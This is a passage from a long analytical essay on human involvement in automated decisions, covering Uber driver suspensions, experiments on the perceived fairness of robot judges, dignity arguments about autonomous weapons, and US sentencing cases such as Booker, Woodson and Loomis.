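Whether a later hearing is respectful enough is a separate question, and American courts have considered a similar one in constitutional cases. Those cases bind government employers and not Uber, but their reasoning is useful. In *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985), a school board had dismissed a security guard for concealing a felony conviction on his job application. He said he had thought it was a misdemeanour. The Supreme Court held that an employee with a right to keep his job must hear the charge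 and the evidence, and have a chance to respond, before he loses it. The response could be brief if a full hearing followed. The Court reasoned partly that dismissal may not be the right outcome even when the facts are clear, and that the employee has the best chance of persuading the employer to use its discretion before it has acted.

The Court was more lenient about suspensions. In *Gilbert v. Homar* (1997), a university suspended a police officer without pay as soon as it learned that he faced a felony drug charge. The Court held that the hearing could wait, because his position was sensitive and the arrest and formal charge gave an independent assurance that the suspension was not baseless. Uber's suspicions of fraud came from its own software, so its drivers had no such independent assurance, even though Uber could say that their suspensions were also temporary.

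People seem to value being heard for its own sake, even when it can't change the decision. In an experiment reported in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990), E. Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley had an experimenter set students a target for a work task. Some students gave their opinion before the experimenter fixed the target, some only afterwards, when it could make no difference, and the rest not at all. Those who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still thought it fairer than those who never spoke did. Satisfaction surveys could therefore be misleading, since a company could make drivers feel better treated by collecting comments it has already decided to ignore.

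A later hearing also has practical drawbacks. The driver earns nothing through the app while he waits, and it is up to him to get the decision changed. He also has to know that he can ask for a hearing. PPC Land cites AP research from April 2026 in which nearly two in five Dutch residents didn't know they had a right to human intervention when an automated system makes a decision about them.

Sometimes a company has good reason to suspend a driver before hearing from him. If a passenger reports an assault, the company shouldn't let him keep driving while it arranges an interview. A hearing afterwards could be enough if it happens within a day or two and the company pays the driver for lost work when the accusation proves false. A suspected detour is less urgent, so Uber could withhold the disputed part of the fare and let the driver keep working until someone has spoken to him. Low ratings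 build up over many trips, which leaves time to ask a driver about them before closing his account permanently. He might explain that he works outside nightclubs, where passengers are drunk and often angry about the price.

The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states must put into national law by 2 December 2026, will require a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a platform worker's account. If an automated system supported the decision, the worker must get written reasons by the day it takes effect, and access to a contact person to discuss it with. He can then ask for a review. These provisions don't expressly require anyone to speak to him before the decision. An employee could therefore still close the Lyon driver's account from the file and learn about the water main afterwards.

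## Robot judge experiments: what people object to in machine decisions

The Dutch regulator thought a human should have looked at the Uber drivers' cases before the company closed their accounts. A driver might agree because a person would listen to him, because a person would get the facts right, or because he doesn't want a machine deciding his livelihood, even if it decides well. Experiments can partly separate these motives by attributing the same decision to different deciders and asking people how fair it was.

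### The trials of John Smith

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, ran two such experiments. In September 2020 they recruited 1,710 Americans, using quotas to match the population on age, gender, race and politics, and gave each one a story about John Smith. In some stories John wants a $2,500 refund for a camera with a smudged lens. In others he asks for bail after police find four pounds of marijuana in his car, or awaits sentencing for manslaughter after a bank teller he was robbing died of a heart attack. In every story he loses, and is refused the refund, denied bail, or given the maximum sentence of fifteen years.

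Three other details varied at random. The decision-maker was either a human or an algorithm, both described as highly competent. John either had a hearing or didn't. In a hearing before the algorithm, he spoke to a computer that transcribed his words, and the algorithm was described as able to then assess his credibility and emotions. The reasoning was either a flowchart that anyone could rerun with different facts or too complex to describe in simple terms. Chen and colleagues call the flowchart version "interpretable". Rerunning the flowchart is like recalculating the nurse's credit score without her second store card, which doesn't require anyone to defend the rule about store cards.

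Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. On average, they rated the algorithm 0.47 points lower than the human. A hearing raised ratings by 0.30 points and interpretable reasoning raised them by 0.31. A second study in March 2021, with 5,086 people and only the bail story, found similar effects. Participants rated the algorithm 0.58 points lower than the human, while a hearing added 0.29 points and interpretability added 0.30.

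In the first study, the gap grew from 0.35 points for the refund to 0.56 for the prison sentence. An increase that size could easily be chance, so the study doesn't establish that people mind a machine more when the stakes are higher.

### What offsetting means

In the second study, the hearing and the flowchart together were worth about as much as the human judge. Chen and colleagues call this "algorithmic offsetting". Adding up the average effects gives the following ratings, measured against a human judge who offers neither:

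| Decider | No hearing, reasoning too complex to follow | Hearing and interpretable reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0 | +0.58 |
| Algorithm | −0.58 | 0 |

An algorithm that holds a hearing and reasons from a flowchart scores about the same as a human judge who does neither, with no significant difference in a direct comparison. But when the human judge does both too, she is ahead again, by 0.58 points. Adding these features can therefore offset the human advantage, which is a fair argument for automation in a court whose judges are too busy to hear anyone, but a poor one for replacing a judge who already holds hearings.

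Participants saw some value in talking to a machine, but it is less clear whether they valued it as much as talking to a human judge. In the first study, a hearing added 0.47 points when the judge was human and 0.13 when it was an algorithm, a difference just short of statistical significance. The second study was designed to have a good chance of detecting a difference that large, but it found a smaller one (0.36 against 0.23) that could be due to chance. About a fifth of the second study's participants misremembered whether John had had a hearing, so its figures probably understate how much a hearing mattered to those who read carefully.

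### Accuracy, thoroughness and what is left over

Chen and colleagues also asked participants how accurate the decider was, whether it had considered all the relevant facts, whether it understood John's perspective, and whether John would have felt he had a good opportunity to speak. Beliefs about accuracy accounted for an estimated 29.3% of the gap, thoroughness for 27.3%, understanding for 12.0% and the opportunity to speak for 2.0%.

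On these figures, people prefer a human judge mostly because they expect a human to do the job better. If so, the preference should fade wherever an algorithm is shown to do better. But a published error rate might not persuade people, since participants doubted the algorithm's accuracy even after reading in the story that it was very accurate.

The analysis depends on the unverifiable assumption that nothing else drives both the beliefs and the fairness ratings. Chen and colleagues adjusted for trust in legal authorities. But someone who dislikes the idea of a robot judge may rate it lower on every question, including accuracy, and that dislike would then appear in the results as a concern about mistakes. The four shares also add up to only about 71%, if adding them is valid at all. The remainder could be a preference for a human as such, or something the survey didn't ask about, like a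 fear of software bugs.

### "The organization hires a professional"

Most offices that use software also keep a person involved. In *Governing algorithmic decisions*, Waldman and Martin (2022) tested how much that person reassures the public. They recruited about 600 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and had each read thirty short descriptions of government decisions, ranging from which potholes to fix to which prisoners to parole. About half the participants read about human deciders and the rest about a computer program. Each description gave an error rate between 10% and 50%, and participants rated the decision's legitimacy on a slider from −100 to +100.

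A program with no safeguards averaged −26. The average rose to −4 if the organisation told citizens about the program, and to +9 if it hired a professional to oversee the program. Human deciders averaged −9. The supervised program scored higher than the human deciders, which suggests that people did not simply want a human to decide. The comparison slightly favours the program, though, because nobody was overseeing the humans.

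The descriptions said only that the organisation had hired this professional, who might have lacked the competence and authority that European guidelines require. Hiring one also didn't reduce the stated error rate. A participant who read that 40% of parole decisions were wrong could still give a higher rating if the description also said that a professional oversaw them. Compared with only notifying citizens, hiring the professional added 19 points for parole and about 2 for potholes. The professional therefore reassured people most about parole, where an ineffective overseer would do the most harm.

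In other experiments, people also liked some human involvement. *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2022) presented participants with predictive policing, school admissions and the placement of refugees, with four degrees of automation. Participants thought it fairest for humans to stay heavily involved while using a machine's predictions, and least fair for the machine to decide alone. *Legit or Not?* (Sanchez Velez, 2025), a student thesis from the Netherlands with 164 participants, found that participants saw automated decisions by local government as less legitimate without human oversight and when the task was complex.

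Waldman and Martin found that, other things being equal, ratings of the program were about 13 points lower for health services and parole than for potholes. Ratings of human deciders were also lower, by 12 points for health services and 10 for parole. Most of the difference in the program's ratings therefore seems to reflect higher standards for any serious decision, rather than reluctance to let machines make it.

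Participants sometimes judged human deciders more harshly than the program. Each additional ten percentage points of error lowered ratings of human deciders by about 15 points and ratings of the program by about 11. When the decision relied on data about people's online browsing, participants rated the program as more legitimate than the humans. Waldman and Martin suggest that people may doubt a human can analyse so much data. People may also dislike an official reading their browsing history, which a program can process without anyone seeing it.

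### When an appeal matters more than an overseer

The same researchers got a different result for companies. Martin and Waldman (2022), in *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*, ran nine surveys about online advertisements, music suggestions, video removals, hiring and insurance claims. Compared with only notifying people, hiring a professional to oversee the program lowered ratings by about 6 points in one survey and made no clear difference in three others. The survey that described human deciders averaged −17, against −21 for the closest survey about a program, a small gap on a 200-point scale. The two surveys also used different groups of people.

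The right to appeal to a review board improved ratings only among people who had lost. They rated the decisions −4 on average without an appeal and +18 with one. Among people who had got what they wanted, an appeal made no significant difference. This fits the idea that people value someone who can still be persuaded, since a person who has just got the job has no need to persuade anyone. If participants learned that the program had used race, they rated its decisions as illegitimate even when the outcome was good, and an appeal barely helped.

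It isn't clear why a professional overseer reassured people about parole boards but not about insurers, because the surveys included no question about it. Participants may trust a government to appoint a real overseer and suspect a company of hiring one for show.

### Reduced to a percentage

In the three experiments in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018), people discussing automated decisions objected to arbitrariness, to generalising from other people, and to indignity. The studies above did not ask participants whether the decision was degrading. The complaint about being reduced to a percentage could apply equally to a human loan officer who refuses anyone scoring below 90. The style of the explanation mattered mainly when the same participant saw several styles and could compare them. A rejected applicant normally gets one letter, so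 rewording it may do little to make her feel the decision was just.

Paul Formosa, Wendy Rogers and colleagues measured felt dignity more directly in *Medical AI and Human Dignity* (2022). Their participants imagined a diagnosis, or a decision about who gets scarce medical resources, made by either a human or an AI system. They generally felt the human treated them with more respect, and they found the AI dehumanising. But while it mattered more who decided when the decision was a diagnosis, for scarce resources it mattered more whether the patient got them. *AI Decision Making with Dignity?* (2022), a companion study of workplace decisions by Sarah Bankins, Formosa and colleagues, found that on some measures people preferred a favourable decision from an AI to an unfavourable one from a human.

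In all these experiments, someone who reads that "a doctor" or "a judge" made the decision will assume the person did what doctors and judges usually do, such as asking questions, explaining things and occasionally changing their minds. Participants may rate the human higher because of that imagined behaviour. To test whether people value the human as such, an experiment has to keep the behaviour the same and change only who people think is responsible for it.

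Research on feeling heard comes closer to doing this. In *AI Can Help People Feel Heard, but an AI Label Diminishes This Impact* (2024), Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak had people describe a situation they were facing and receive a reply. AI-written replies made people feel more heard than human-written ones, but people felt less heard if they thought an AI had written the reply. In *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy* (2025), Matan Rubin and colleagues similarly found that people considered AI-written replies more empathic when they were labelled as human-written.

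The words were the same, so the label must have made the difference. This is the best evidence that people value something beyond what a human usually does, and it gives some support to the strong dignity claim, that a human's involvement matters in itself. But it supports at least as well the view that people want to be understood and don't believe software understands them. Also, nobody in these studies was deciding anything about the participants. A driver who wants his account back might care more about whether the reply restored his income than about who wrote it.

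### Feeling fairly treated

Participants in Chen and colleagues' studies spent a few minutes considering the troubles of a fictional man, John Smith. They had to guess whether he felt he could speak, whereas the students in Lind, Kanfer and Earley's experiment judged their own treatment. The John Smith studies also predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022. People who now talk to chatbots every day may have higher or lower expectations of a hearing before a machine.

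Even a perfect survey would measure only perceived fairness. Chen and colleagues accept that people can believe a procedure is fair when it isn't, and that an institution could exploit this with sham hearings or untrue explanations. Their participants read that the algorithm considered what John said but couldn't check it, and a real defendant would usually have to trust the court in the same way. People may also underrate the fairness of an accurate algorithm with a proper appeal simply because they aren't used to it.

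Legitimacy also depends on whether anyone should have been given the power to decide, which participants weren't in a position to judge. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) criticises much research on fair machine learning for trying to make the exercise of power fair without asking this question. For example, a benefits office could score well on fairness while using software that no law allows it to use.

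An agency might still cite public approval as evidence that its human reviewers do something useful. It could easily check this with a survey that tells half the participants that the reviewer reverses the software's decision whenever a claimant proves it wrong, and the other half that she has no power to reverse decisions. If the survey says only that a professional oversees the system, as Waldman and Martin did, people will probably assume that she can reverse its decisions.

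## Autonomous weapons: dignity when the decision is to kill

Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it can select and attack targets without further human action. In the robot judge experiments, people seemed to prefer a human judge mostly because they expected a human to judge better. Many opponents of autonomous weapons, however, want a human to decide whether to kill someone even if a machine would make fewer mistakes. Christof Heyns, then the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings, raised the issue with the Human Rights Council in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013). He asked whether it might be inherently wrong to let machines decide whom to kill, even if they obeyed the laws of war and saved lives overall.

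In a hypothetical case, an army wants to stop enemy soldiers from crossing a bridge. It can send a drone that circles for three hours and fires at anyone its software classifies as an enemy soldier. In trials, 2 of every 100 attacks the software chose hit a civilian, compared with 5 of every 100 that human pilots chose. If error correction were the only purpose of oversight, the army should let the software decide. The people on the bridge can't explain themselves to the software or to a pilot, so they can't get the kind of hearing that Uber's drivers wanted.

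### A human has to make the decision

Heyns's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is wrong to take a life unless a human being has weighed that life and accepted responsibility for ending it.
2. When an autonomous weapon selects its own target, no human has weighed that person's life.
3. It is therefore wrong to kill with such a weapon, however accurate it is.

He calls this an overriding consideration, so if he is right, no level of technical performance can justify the weapon. UN News' *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots* quotes him as saying that taking any life deserves "as a minimum some deliberation".

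Some of his arguments for the first premise are about results. He points out that after two world wars, the people who had made the central military decisions founded the United Nations, and he thinks they did so because they had to live with the consequences of those decisions. He also says that soldiers sometimes show more compassion than the law demands, which a machine built to meet the legal minimum would never do. Evidence that autonomous weapons led to fewer or gentler wars would count against these arguments, but not against the claim that a life deserves deliberation.

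In *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, Asaro (2012), a philosopher of technology, argues first that following the laws of war requires judgment. Soldiers must distinguish combatants from civilians, and must not cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military advantage. Under Red Cross guidance, for example, a civilian who joins the fighting loses his protection from attack only if his act is likely to do enough harm, would cause it directly, and is meant to help one side against the other. A farmer with a rifle at a roadblock may be there only to protect his village from looters.

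His second premise is that a commander can delegate this judgment only to someone who can be responsible for it, which rules out a machine. He concludes that a human must make an informed and considered decision every time anyone uses lethal force. He compares this requirement with due process, which he understands as a right to question whether a rule should apply in one's own case.

The first premise alone would not support a permanent ban. Asaro wrote in 2012 that no known computer system could draw insight from contradictory perspectives as a court does. That is less obvious now that chatbots routinely write arguments on both sides of a case. But he also says that no level of performance would make a machine an acceptable replacement, and this claim depends on the second premise. Someone who thinks the commander could take responsibility for whatever the drone does will not accept that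 premise.

### Respect and the right reasons

The philosopher Sparrow, in *Robots and Respect*, considers an argument based on Thomas Nagel's account of the ethics of war:

1. Even in war, anything we intentionally do to a person must be "aimed at him as a subject", which means treating him as a person and not as part of the situation.
2. Killing someone in this way requires the killer to acknowledge the facts that make him a legitimate target, including the possibility that he isn't one.
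3. A machine can't acknowledge anything, and if it selects the target, nobody else does so either.
4. Killing with an autonomous weapon therefore disrespects the person it kills.

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser thought the existing objections to autonomous weapons were too contingent, as *Should we stop killer robots* (2015) explains, and wanted one that better engineering could not remove. They therefore assume that a future weapon makes moral decisions as well as a human does. They argue that a decision to kill should be made for the right reasons, that acting for a reason requires something like beliefs and desires, and that software has neither. They conclude that even a weapon that always picked the right target would not pick it for the right reasons.

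They compare the weapon to a racist soldier who enlists because he wants to kill people of the enemy's ethnicity, but obeys every rule and kills only legitimate targets. Most of us would still object to an army that knowingly sent him to fight. A soldier who feels no moral concern at all is more like a machine, and they think we should object to sending him too. But they accept that a large enough reduction in mistakes could outweigh this objection.

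Two of the three have since acknowledged a problem with the argument. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, point out that a machine that can't act for the right reasons can't act for the wrong ones either. If most soldiers killed out of hatred, a concern about motives would favour replacing them with machines. *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons* rejects the argument. The examples of the two soldiers show that we care about more than whom a soldier kills, but we may dislike the racist soldier for his hatred, which the drone doesn't share, or because we expect him to break the rules eventually.

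### Bombs and mines do not deliberate either

Sparrow raises the objection to the argument from respect that existing weapons don't weigh anyone's life either. An officer who fires a cruise missile at a set of coordinates probably doesn't know who is there, and a landmine kills whoever steps on it. If the drone is a tool, like the missile, the relationship that matters is between the officer who launches it and the people it kills. The officer can acknowledge that they are human and act for good reasons without knowing who they are.

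One reply is that the older weapons are objectionable too. Heyns counts the lack of a human decision among the reasons for the ban on landmines, and Sparrow observes that many people are uneasy about anonymous long-range killing. Another reply is that the comparison weakens as the software does more. If the drone spends three hours deciding which of sixty people to shoot, it is harder to say that the officer decided to kill the three it chose. But Sparrow thinks some weapons in early development will have no agency, so this reply may not apply to them.

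He therefore falls back on what using such a weapon expresses. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes the enemy no suffering, yet it is a war crime because it shows contempt for his humanity. What counts as contempt depends partly on shared conventions. Sparrow cites a survey showing strong public hostility to robots that are allowed to kill, and argues that using them would therefore express disrespect. He admits that relying on convention makes the case "much weaker than critics might prefer".

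This objection is weaker partly because conventions change. If people became used to autonomous weapons over twenty years, as they have become used to cruise missiles, it would fade. Skerker and colleagues also doubt the comparison with weapons that are generally considered evil in themselves, such as poison gas and napalm. Those weapons cause gratuitous suffering, while a bullet from a drone hurts no more than one from a soldier.

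They propose a different foundation, which they call the martial contract. Soldiers give up their right not to be attacked, but only to other people who can understand the value of a life. A machine has no projects and no sense of its own mortality, so it can't understand the value of the life it takes. An army that sends one attacks soldiers in a way they never agreed to. This explains, without relying on opinion polls, why being human could matter. But it is unclear why soldiers couldn't agree to a different contract, especially if both armies used such weapons. The argument also barely addresses civilians, who never gave up their right not to be attacked.

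Other critics doubt that dignity is the right concept. The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher argued in a 2016 essay that people use the word too freely. In his view, a weapon violates dignity because of what it does to its victims, such as keeping them in constant fear, and a piloted aircraft can do that too. Sharkey (2018) accepts that autonomous weapons can compromise dignity but says other weapons and technologies do too. Because the concept is also ambiguous, she advises opponents not to rely on it alone. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* instead makes dignity the leading argument for a ban.

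Birnbacher's objection answers the claim that the victim experiences an additional harm, since a man shot from behind never learns what shot him, but it doesn't answer Heyns, who is concerned with how the decision was made. Sharkey's point is harder to answer, because an opponent of the drone must then explain why armies may keep their missiles. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* offers a compromise by leaving open whether these weapons could meet a standard of basic respect under some conditions.

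### Would fewer deaths show more respect?

In the bridge case, sending human pilots instead of the drone would kill three more civilians in every hundred attacks. Their families could fairly ask whose dignity the army was protecting. Skerker and colleagues report a similar argument based on Nagel himself. Nagel objected to attacking an army through the lives of its civilian countrymen, so a weapon that avoided civilians altogether would satisfy him on that point better than any human pilot.

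Sparrow answers that the number of deaths isn't the only thing that matters. An army that negligently killed two civilians for every ten combatants could not excuse itself by saying that other armies kill three. We can expect a soldier never to target civilians, because he is free not to, but we can't reasonably expect this of a machine with a known error rate. Defenders of the weapons also say that civilians in a war zone might prefer the machines to frightened, badly trained troops. Sparrow replies that such consent is coerced, since the civilians can choose only which danger they face. That is true, but they would still be choosing the smaller danger, and anyone who overrules them for the sake of dignity ought to explain why.

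Asaro's more practical answer is that if software can tell civilians from combatants better than a soldier can, the army should use it to advise the soldier. This works particularly well if the soldier can only refuse attacks, not add any. Suppose the software proposes 100 attacks and 2 of them would hit civilians. An officer who must approve each one might stop both or neither, but she can't increase the number. She may also refuse some legitimate attacks, and the soldiers she lets across the bridge may kill people on the other side. That objection to human control is different from the objection that it kills more civilians at the bridge.

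The conflict arises when there is no time to ask her or no radio link. Sparrow says that speed and the ability to operate without communications are two of the main military advantages of autonomy, so an army that always waits for approval gives up much of what it wanted. The most urgent cases are often defences against incoming missiles, where the dignity argument doesn't apply because the target has nobody on board. The argument does apply to a drone hunting soldiers behind enemy lines while its radio is jammed. Heyns would forbid that attack however many lives were at stake, while Purves and his colleagues would take that number into account.

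### What "meaningful human control" is for

Diplomats and campaigners often demand "meaningful human control" over weapons. As Wilson and colleagues report, the philosopher Linda Eggert analyses the phrase in terms of the problems of compliance, dignity and responsibility. The human has a different job in each. If the problem is compliance with the law, a person is useful when she prevents unlawful attacks, as in Davidovic's example of stopping a drone that has mistaken a man with a carpet for one with a rocket launcher. If the problem is responsibility, it may be enough to name in advance a commander who will answer for whatever the drone does. Solving the dignity problem seems to require someone to consider the particular man on the bridge before he dies, which neither of the other jobs does. A government can therefore support meaningful human control without accepting the dignity argument.

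Official positions differ in the same way. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". One of its stated aims is to make unintended attacks less likely, which is a form of error correction. The directive doesn't require a person to approve each attack.

Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has called, on both legal and ethical grounds, for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects nobody can adequately predict. It wants limits on the targets, duration and area of use of other autonomous weapons. It objects that software would in effect replace human decisions about life and death.

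Governments have discussed these weapons at the UN since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. They asked their expert group to report to a review conference in November 2026 on what an agreement might contain. The group's 2025 draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", mainly to ensure compliance with the laws of war. At separate General Assembly talks in May 2025, Human Rights Watch (2025) argued that the weapons would undermine human dignity and non-discrimination, and warned that police could use them to frighten protesters. Governments can agree on compliance more easily than on dignity, since they have already accepted the laws of war. But compliance would become a weaker reason for human control if machines came to comply with those laws better than people do.

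### The last link

A test for dignity must be stricter than a test for compliance. *Ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems* notes that some non-instrumental arguments support particularly restrictive readings of meaningful human control. Davidovic writes that most accounts of dignity require the human who is the last link before a death to also be, in a meaningful sense, its "proximate cause", or immediate cause.

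The officer who launches the drone and leaves it to circle for three hours fails this test, because the software later chooses whom to shoot. An officer who watches the screen and has four seconds to stop each attack also fails, because the drone fires if she does nothing. Heyns adds that a supervisor's power to override may be only nominal, because the machine decides too fast or she can't see the information it used. The human therefore needs a constitutive role, in which the drone doesn't fire unless she acts.

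Having a person approve each attack isn't enough, however. Asaro says that a poorly trained person who approves targets as they stream past on a screen may be no better than an automaton. He requires the person who decides to have time to deliberate, suitable training and good information, and to be accountable for the decision.

She needs to see what makes the man a legitimate target, and anything that might change that, such as a dropped rifle or a wounded friend on his back. She doesn't need to know his name. A box on the screen reading "combatant, 94%" gives her the software's conclusion without the facts behind it. She also needs enough time to doubt what she sees, ask for another camera angle and refuse. This might take ten seconds for a soldier firing from the bridge and much longer for the farmer at the roadblock. She can't rely on the drone to refer only the uncertain cases to her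 because, as Sparrow argues, recognising a morally difficult case takes the same ability as deciding one.

The cruise missile is a harder case. An officer who fires one at a barracks chooses the place and time, and no software chooses the victims afterwards, so she makes the final decision to kill in a way that someone who lays a mine does not. But she hasn't considered each soldier inside, and if dignity requires that, it also rules out most long-range bombing. Asaro's principle requires only a considered decision about the lives at stake in each use of force, and one decision could cover everyone in the barracks. On that reading, the principle permits the missile and forbids the mine, which is a reasonable answer to the objection that older weapons don't deliberate either.

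An army could check part of this by mixing recordings of people surrendering into the officer's training feed and seeing whether she refuses to fire. It could also pick some of her real approvals and ask what made each person a target and what would have changed her mind. These checks would show whether the attack depended on her judgment, but not whether she felt how serious the decision was. The racist soldier could pass them easily. If Purves, Jenkins and Strawser are right that motives matter, an army can't use a log of approvals to prove that it has met their standard.

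Human oversight is most likely to fail when people approve a list of targets. In April 2024, Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* that Israeli officers spent about 20 seconds on each person marked by a system called Lavender before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was a man. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. If Abraham's report is accurate, the officers had a constitutive role but didn't give the people on the list the consideration that Heyns and Asaro require.

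More time would help, but it would not be enough if the approval came too early. Suppose an officer spends an hour on each of forty men's files on Monday and approves them all as targets. On Thursday, a drone identifies someone as one of them and fires. The man may have surrendered since Monday, or the software may have mistaken his brother for him. The software made the last judgment about who he was and whether he was still a target. To make that judgment herself, the officer would have to look again on Thursday, with the man on her screen and the ability to stop the strike.

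## Criminal sentencing: individualized judgment, equity and mercy

Unlike the officer at the bridge, a judge passing sentence has weeks to prepare, a report on the offender's life, and the offender in the room. American legislators and courts have changed their minds several times about how freely she may use what she learns about him.

Federal judges could once choose almost any sentence up to the legal maximum, and they gave similar offenders very different terms. Congress responded in 1984 with the Sentencing Reform Act, which created a commission to write guidelines. The guidelines were binding from 1987 until 2005 and have been advisory since. Although they need no computer, they work like a simple automated decision system, in which someone enters a few facts and gets back a number of months.

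### Booker's box in the grid

The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Sentencing Process* explains how judges calculate a sentencing range. The judge works out an offence level from 1 to 43, then puts the offender in one of six criminal history categories. A table gives a range of months for each of the 258 combinations. Judges sentenced 61,678 people under this system in fiscal year 2024.

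One of the best-known sentencing calculations concerned a man called Booker. A jury convicted him of possessing crack cocaine with intent to distribute it, having heard that he had 92.5 grams in his duffel bag. Under the rules of the time, that amount put him at offense level 32, and his record put him in criminal history category VI, the worst. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing Table* (2025) still gives a range of 210 to 262 months for that combination, or 17½ to nearly 22 years. The range for a first offender at the same level is 121 to 151 months.

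At the sentencing hearing, the judge found it more likely than not that Booker had possessed another 566 grams and had obstructed justice. Those findings moved Booker down the same column to a range of 360 months to life. The judge gave him the minimum, which was still 98 months more than the longest sentence the jury's findings allowed.

In *United States v. Booker* (2005), five U.S. Supreme Court justices held that increasing a sentence under binding guidelines because of facts found by a judge, not a jury, violated the right to a jury trial. A different group of five chose to remedy this by striking out the provision that made the guidelines binding. Judges must still calculate and consider the guideline range, but they can sentence outside it. They regained this discretion because of a dispute over who should find the facts, not because the Court thought Booker deserved more individual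 attention. The New York Times reported that the Justice Department feared wider disparities. Congress had asked the Sentencing Commission both to avoid unwarranted disparities and to leave room for individualized sentences, and it is hard to pursue one goal further without compromising the other.

Until recently a judge could "depart" from the guideline range for a reason recognised in the guidelines manual, or "vary" from it because of the broader factors in the sentencing statute, including the offender's history and character. Courts had come to skip the departure step routinely, according to The Federal Docket's *2025 U.S. Sentencing Guidelines Go Into Effect*. The U.S. Sentencing Commission removed that step on 1 November 2025, and its *2025 Amendments in Brief* (2025) gives the steady shift towards variances as the reason. A judge now calculates the range and then chooses a sentence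 by considering all the statutory factors, according to the National Law Review's *2025 Update to the U.S. Sentencing Guidelines* (2025).

Deleting a list of exceptions does not cut judges' discretion, because a fact that used to justify a departure can still justify a variance. But without an official list of unusual cases, judges have to recognise them themselves. A smaller change has a similar effect. The U.S. Sentencing Commission (2026) deleted 26 of the 298 offence characteristics that adjust the offence level, because judges rarely applied them. Each described a few unusual crimes, and the people who commit those crimes will depend more on the judge noticing what was unusual. The commission set 1 November 2026 as the effective date. *Sentencing Commission Votes To Enact Modest Reform Agenda* (Bishop, 2026) reported that the commission had declined to make more far-reaching changes.

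### The man in the car

The constitutional case for individualized sentencing comes from a robbery in North Carolina in June 1974. James Tyrone Woodson, who had been drinking heavily, waited outside a convenience store as a lookout while two other men went in. The prosecution's own evidence was that one of them, Luby Waxton, had hit Woodson that evening and threatened to kill him if he didn't come along, and that Waxton then shot the cashier dead. The other man, who carried out the money, pleaded guilty to lesser charges and got a prison term. Woodson refused to plead guilty to anything because he said Waxton had forced him. The jury convicted Woodson and Waxton of first-degree murder, which carried an automatic death sentence.

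In 1972 the U.S. Supreme Court struck down death sentences imposed by juries who had no standards to guide them. North Carolina responded by making the death sentence automatic, which took away the jury's choice. *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976) set aside the new sentences too, by five votes to four. Three justices wrote that the law treated offenders as "members of a faceless, undifferentiated mass". The other two in the majority thought the death penalty was always unconstitutional, so the argument for considering each offender individually had only three votes. Those three also limited it to death sentences. For prison terms, they regarded individual consideration as good policy but not a constitutional requirement, so nobody could use *Woodson* to attack the sentencing grid.

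They also made the more practical objection that an automatic sentence moves the jury's discretion into the verdict, where no standards apply. American juries had long refused to convict people who were plainly guilty of murder, to save them from execution. Justice Rehnquist replied in dissent that one stubborn juror in twelve can block a conviction, so those acquittals are weak evidence of what society thinks. That is a fair point about society, but it doesn't show that automatic sentences remove discretion. The prosecutor also used discretion when he let one robber plead guilty to lesser charges and refused the same offer from Waxton without giving a reason.

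Woodson and 120 other prisoners escaped execution because of the ruling, according to the Death Penalty Information Center, and he left prison in 1993.

### What Loomis's judge could do with a score

Eric Loomis faced five charges over a drive-by shooting in Wisconsin. He denied taking part, and pleaded guilty only to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His presentence report included an assessment by COMPAS, a commercial program that rates the risk of reoffending from one to ten. It rated him a high risk for reoffending before trial, reoffending in general and committing violence. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record on supervision and the risk assessment. He sentenced Loomis to eleven years, six of them in prison.

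Loomis argued that the score denied him an individualized sentence because it came from data about other people. COMPAS does predict the behaviour of groups, according to its developer's guide. A young, unemployed man with an early first arrest and a history of failing on supervision can score high for risk of violence even if he has never committed a violent offence.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) accepted that a sentence determined by a risk score would raise a constitutional problem. But it upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that a judge who weighs the score alongside everything else has more information about the individual. A judge may use a score to divert a low-risk offender from prison, to assess whether someone can be supervised safely in the community, and to set the terms of that supervision. She may not use it to decide whether to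 imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. Nor can the score be the deciding factor on community supervision, and she must state other reasons that independently support the sentence. The presentence report must also include warnings that the formula is secret, that scores describe groups, that some studies question how the program classifies minority offenders, that nobody has validated it on Wisconsin's population, and that its makers did not develop it for sentencing.

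I doubt that a judge could keep the permitted and forbidden uses apart. An offender who can't live safely in the community goes to prison, so a score that informs the judgment about safety also informs the decision to imprison. The chief justice tried to clarify the difference in a separate opinion, saying that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. Loomis's judge later said that he would have imposed the same sentence without the score, and the court accepted this. He may well have been right, but his independent reasons for the sentence don't prove it, because a judge can find such reasons afterwards, as the embarrassed loan officer did.

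Justice Abrahamson, who also agreed with the result, would have required judges to explain on the record the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance to the defendant. A judge can't easily do that without thinking about the person being sentenced. Abrahamson added that the justices had repeatedly asked the lawyers how COMPAS worked and got few answers.

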